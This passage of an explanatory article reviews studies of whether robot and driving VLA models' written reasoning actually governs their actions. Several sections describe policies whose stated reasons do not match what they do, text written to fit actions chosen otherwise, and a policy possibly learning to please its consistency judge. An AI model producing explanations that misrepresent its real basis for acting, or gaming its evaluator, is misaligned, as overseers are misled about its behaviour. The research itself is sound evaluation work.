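| The text places the plate on the left, but it is on the right. The arm relies on the text and goes left. | No | Yes | Yes |
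| The network works out where the plate is, then uses this position separately for the text and for the movement. | Yes | Yes, as a report | No |

In the last case, the text is accurate, so an engineer could learn something from it, but editing it wouldn't change what the robot does, just as pushing down a speedometer's needle doesn't slow the car. Some researchers define faithfulness more strictly and exclude this case, because they require the action to depend on the stated steps.

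### When better driving comes without better reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives one of these stricter definitions, separating functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. The paper examines Alpamayo, a VLA that writes a text and then plans a car's path. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator compared the texts Alpamayo wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often became more accurate even when the text had stayed much the same or become worse. The study can't establish how closely text and driving are linked, because it divides only 200 scenes among several categories, but it does show that better driving is poor evidence of better reasons.

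Under their definition, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in a faithful policy's text must lead to a right turn, whatever the images would otherwise have suggested. Testing this throughout training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues check for consistency instead. They trained a model called Pinocchio to judge five links:

- from the scene to its description
- from the description to the justification
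- from the justification to the decision
- from the decision to the planned path
- from the justification directly to the planned path

The researchers then used Pinocchio's judgments as part of the reward for a driving policy. On German roads, which the policy had not seen in training, 61.4% of its outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded mainly for an accurate path. The policy trained with Pinocchio's judgments had a path error about 4% larger. However, the researchers measured consistency with Gemini, the same model that had labelled Pinocchio's training data, so the policy may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent.

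Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy must pass such checks if the judge is perfect, but they stress that an unfaithful policy can pass too. It could choose its path from the images and then write a text to match. Rewarding consistency might make such a text more convincing.

They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their policy's text and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The tests compared only planned paths, which no car drove, even in simulation.

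Driving benchmarks usually score only the path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding tests that alter the text and measure how the path changes.

### A false grasp and an unchanged movement

In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, DeepThinkVLA had to put cream cheese in a bowl. While the arm was still approaching the cream cheese, the model's text described it as already in the gripper and gave placing it in the bowl as the next step. The researchers replaced this text with a correct one, in which the next step was to pick up the cream cheese, but the planned movements hardly changed.

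To make such corrections automatically, they trained a separate model, TRUST, which looks at the camera images and the unfinished text and estimates whether the finished text will be correct. When the estimate is too low, TRUST rescores the ten most probable next tokens. If the policy gives token $w$ the probability $\pi(w)$, the new probability is

$$\pi_{\text{TRUST}}(w)\propto\pi(w)\,e^{\beta(g(w)-\bar g)},$$

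where $g(w)$ is TRUST's score for the text with that token added, $\bar g$ is the average score of the ten tokens, and $\beta$ sets the strength. With only two candidates, suppose the policy gives "holding" a probability of 80% and "approaching" 20%, and TRUST scores them −0.2 and 0.2. With $\beta=10$, the value used for DeepThinkVLA, the probability of "approaching" rises to 93%.

This improved the text. The share of correct statements about the grasp rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of appropriate next steps from 68.8% to 85.9%, as judged by another AI model. But over 1,509 runs on LIBERO-Plus, task success went from 78.86% to 78.26%, because the corrections fixed 68 failed runs but caused 77 otherwise successful runs to fail.

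The improvement may be smaller in everyday use, because TRUST's dataset contains only scenes for which the policy had produced contradictory texts.

To find out why more accurate texts had barely changed task success, the researchers also replaced the text directly in 100 runs:

| Text supplied to the policy | Task success |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
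| No text | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though an effect of up to about 10 points could have gone undetected. Changing the text did affect the robot's movements, but the text's meaning seemed to make little difference. The gripper command differed from the original run in 19.1% of the action sequences with correct text and in 18.6% with no text.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded better to corrections. As it approached a junction to turn left, its text focused on the green light for traffic heading straight on, but the left-turn arrow was yellow. With a corrected text, the car slowed towards a stop instead of continuing. TRUST raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 simulated drives in which the uncorrected policy had strayed furthest from the reference path, collisions fell from 46 to 32.

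The overall benefit is less clear. Across all 888 drives, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which is not statistically significant. Collisions in the other 588 drives must therefore have risen from 98 to 104. Karnik and colleagues make a reasonable case that Alpamayo's text influences its driving, but correcting the text did not make the car safer everywhere.

### A correct text that rescues the task

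Trinh and colleagues also tested DeepThinkVLA but found a large effect. They used LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks set in the same scene. The bowl, plate, stove and wine bottle are present every time, so the policy needs words as well as images to determine whether to put the bowl on the plate or turn on the stove.

The researchers gave the policy an instruction that named the wrong object, then tried to correct its behaviour by replacing the text it generates before acting. They got the correct text by running the policy separately on the current image with the right instruction. They supplied this text before each set of ten actions and left the wrong instruction in place. Each condition had 600 runs.

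| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The correct text recovered 47.8 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000 if each task were equally likely to improve or get worse. The gains ranged from 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack to 86.7 for turning on the stove. For putting the bowl on the plate, success rose from 48.3% to 66.7%.

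The repair still left success 38 points below its normal level, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that the gap would be 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the policy directly, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted its behavior. The researchers didn't test the wrong instruction with no text, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from supplying a correct text and how much from removing a wrong one.

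The same influence can do harm, since Trinh and colleagues also found that wrong text can degrade the policy's behaviour.

### Why both results can be true of one policy

These findings look contradictory, but the experiments asked different things of the text.

| | Little effect (Karnik and colleagues) | Large effect (Trinh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All four LIBERO groups, with changed textures, lighting and distracting objects | LIBERO-Goal, where only words identify the task |
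| Instruction | Correct | Wrong |
| What the correction mainly supplied | Whether the gripper holds the object, and what to do next | Which task to do |
| Other source of this information | Camera images and instruction | None |
| Success before the correction | 78.9% | 11.5% |
| Measures | Task success and movements of the arm and gripper | Task success |

The most important difference is probably in the information available to the policy. When DeepThinkVLA writes its own text from the images and a correct instruction, the text can't add any information about the scene. It may present the existing information in a more convenient form, but the policy can manage without the text. When the instruction was wrong, the policy could find the right task only in the correct text.

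The text may therefore determine which object the robot goes to, while the images determine when it closes the gripper. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could keep the tasks, starting states and measures the same and vary only whether the instruction is correct and whether the edited statement concerns the object or the grasp.

Corrections also had less room to improve success in Karnik and colleagues' experiment. If a run fails because the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, a correct statement about the grasp won't help. So even if the policy used some of the corrections, the improvement in success could have been too small to notice.

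### Choosing actions that match the plan

If a policy doesn't reliably follow its own text, another program can select actions that do. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, call their version SEAL. It works like this:

1. The policy writes a plan with the steps already completed and the next one, such as picking up the soup.
2. It generates ten possible action sequences for that step.
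3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
4. A vision-language model compares each predicted final image with the plan.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL makes the action depend on the text without retraining. On familiar tasks, the policy's plans were already correct, so most failures came from the actions. SEAL raised the success rate on these tasks to between 94% and 97%. The rate stayed above 91% with reworded instructions but fell to 45% with a new camera position and background, which was still more than 17 points above the next-best method. SEAL also improved success by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar steps, such as putting into a basket two objects that had never appeared together in one instruction.

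These results depend on very good predictions. The outcome predictor was a copy of the simulator the robot worked in, so it could accurately calculate what each sequence would do. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and Wu and colleagues did not test either.

Suppose 40% of the candidate sequences would complete the step. Ten independent candidates would then include at least one good sequence 99.4% of the time, and SEAL would find it if its prediction and judging were perfect. Now suppose the world model is inaccurate, so that 10% of good sequences fail the check and 20% of bad ones pass. A sequence that passes would then be good only 75% of the time. If only 10% of the candidates were good, this would fall to 33%.

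SEAL also can't help if all ten candidates are bad, and if the plan is wrong, SEAL makes the robot carry it out more reliably. The judge gets only an image from the start of the run and the predicted final image, so it could miss a bowl with raw chicken touching a clean plate in between.

### Reading the text as a prediction

A robot's text can help a person predict its next action even if the text isn't faithful, as long as the two usually agree. Karnik and colleagues measured how often they agree in DeepThinkVLA. When the text contained an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper stayed practically still during the next ten actions 76.1% of the time. This is not always a failure, because the arm may still have been on its way to the object. But when the gripper did move, it moved in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time, so a person near the robot can't safely rely on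 the text to predict whether the gripper will open or close.

Another policy may be much more reliable, so its developers need to publish the same kind of figure for it. Even a high figure applies only to the conditions of the test. Text and action may agree because both depend on where the plate usually stands, or because the text describes where the plate is while the arm moves to a memorised location. In either case, moving the plate may break the agreement. To check, testers have to change the text and the scene separately, much as researchers clamp an internal feature to see whether it controls the arm.

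The text is an even weaker guide to later behaviour. DeepThinkVLA writes a new text after ten actions, and the new text need not follow an earlier statement such as "I will keep the bowl level". Corrections to the text are just as short-lived. Trinh and colleagues had to supply a correct text every time the policy planned new actions, and doing so didn't change the policy's weights. Editing the text therefore only overrides the error, which can return in the next run.

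Suppose a robot writes that it will stop if a hand comes near. That gives testers a reason to check, but before relying on it they would have to move a dummy hand towards the robot in many different situations and count how often it stops.
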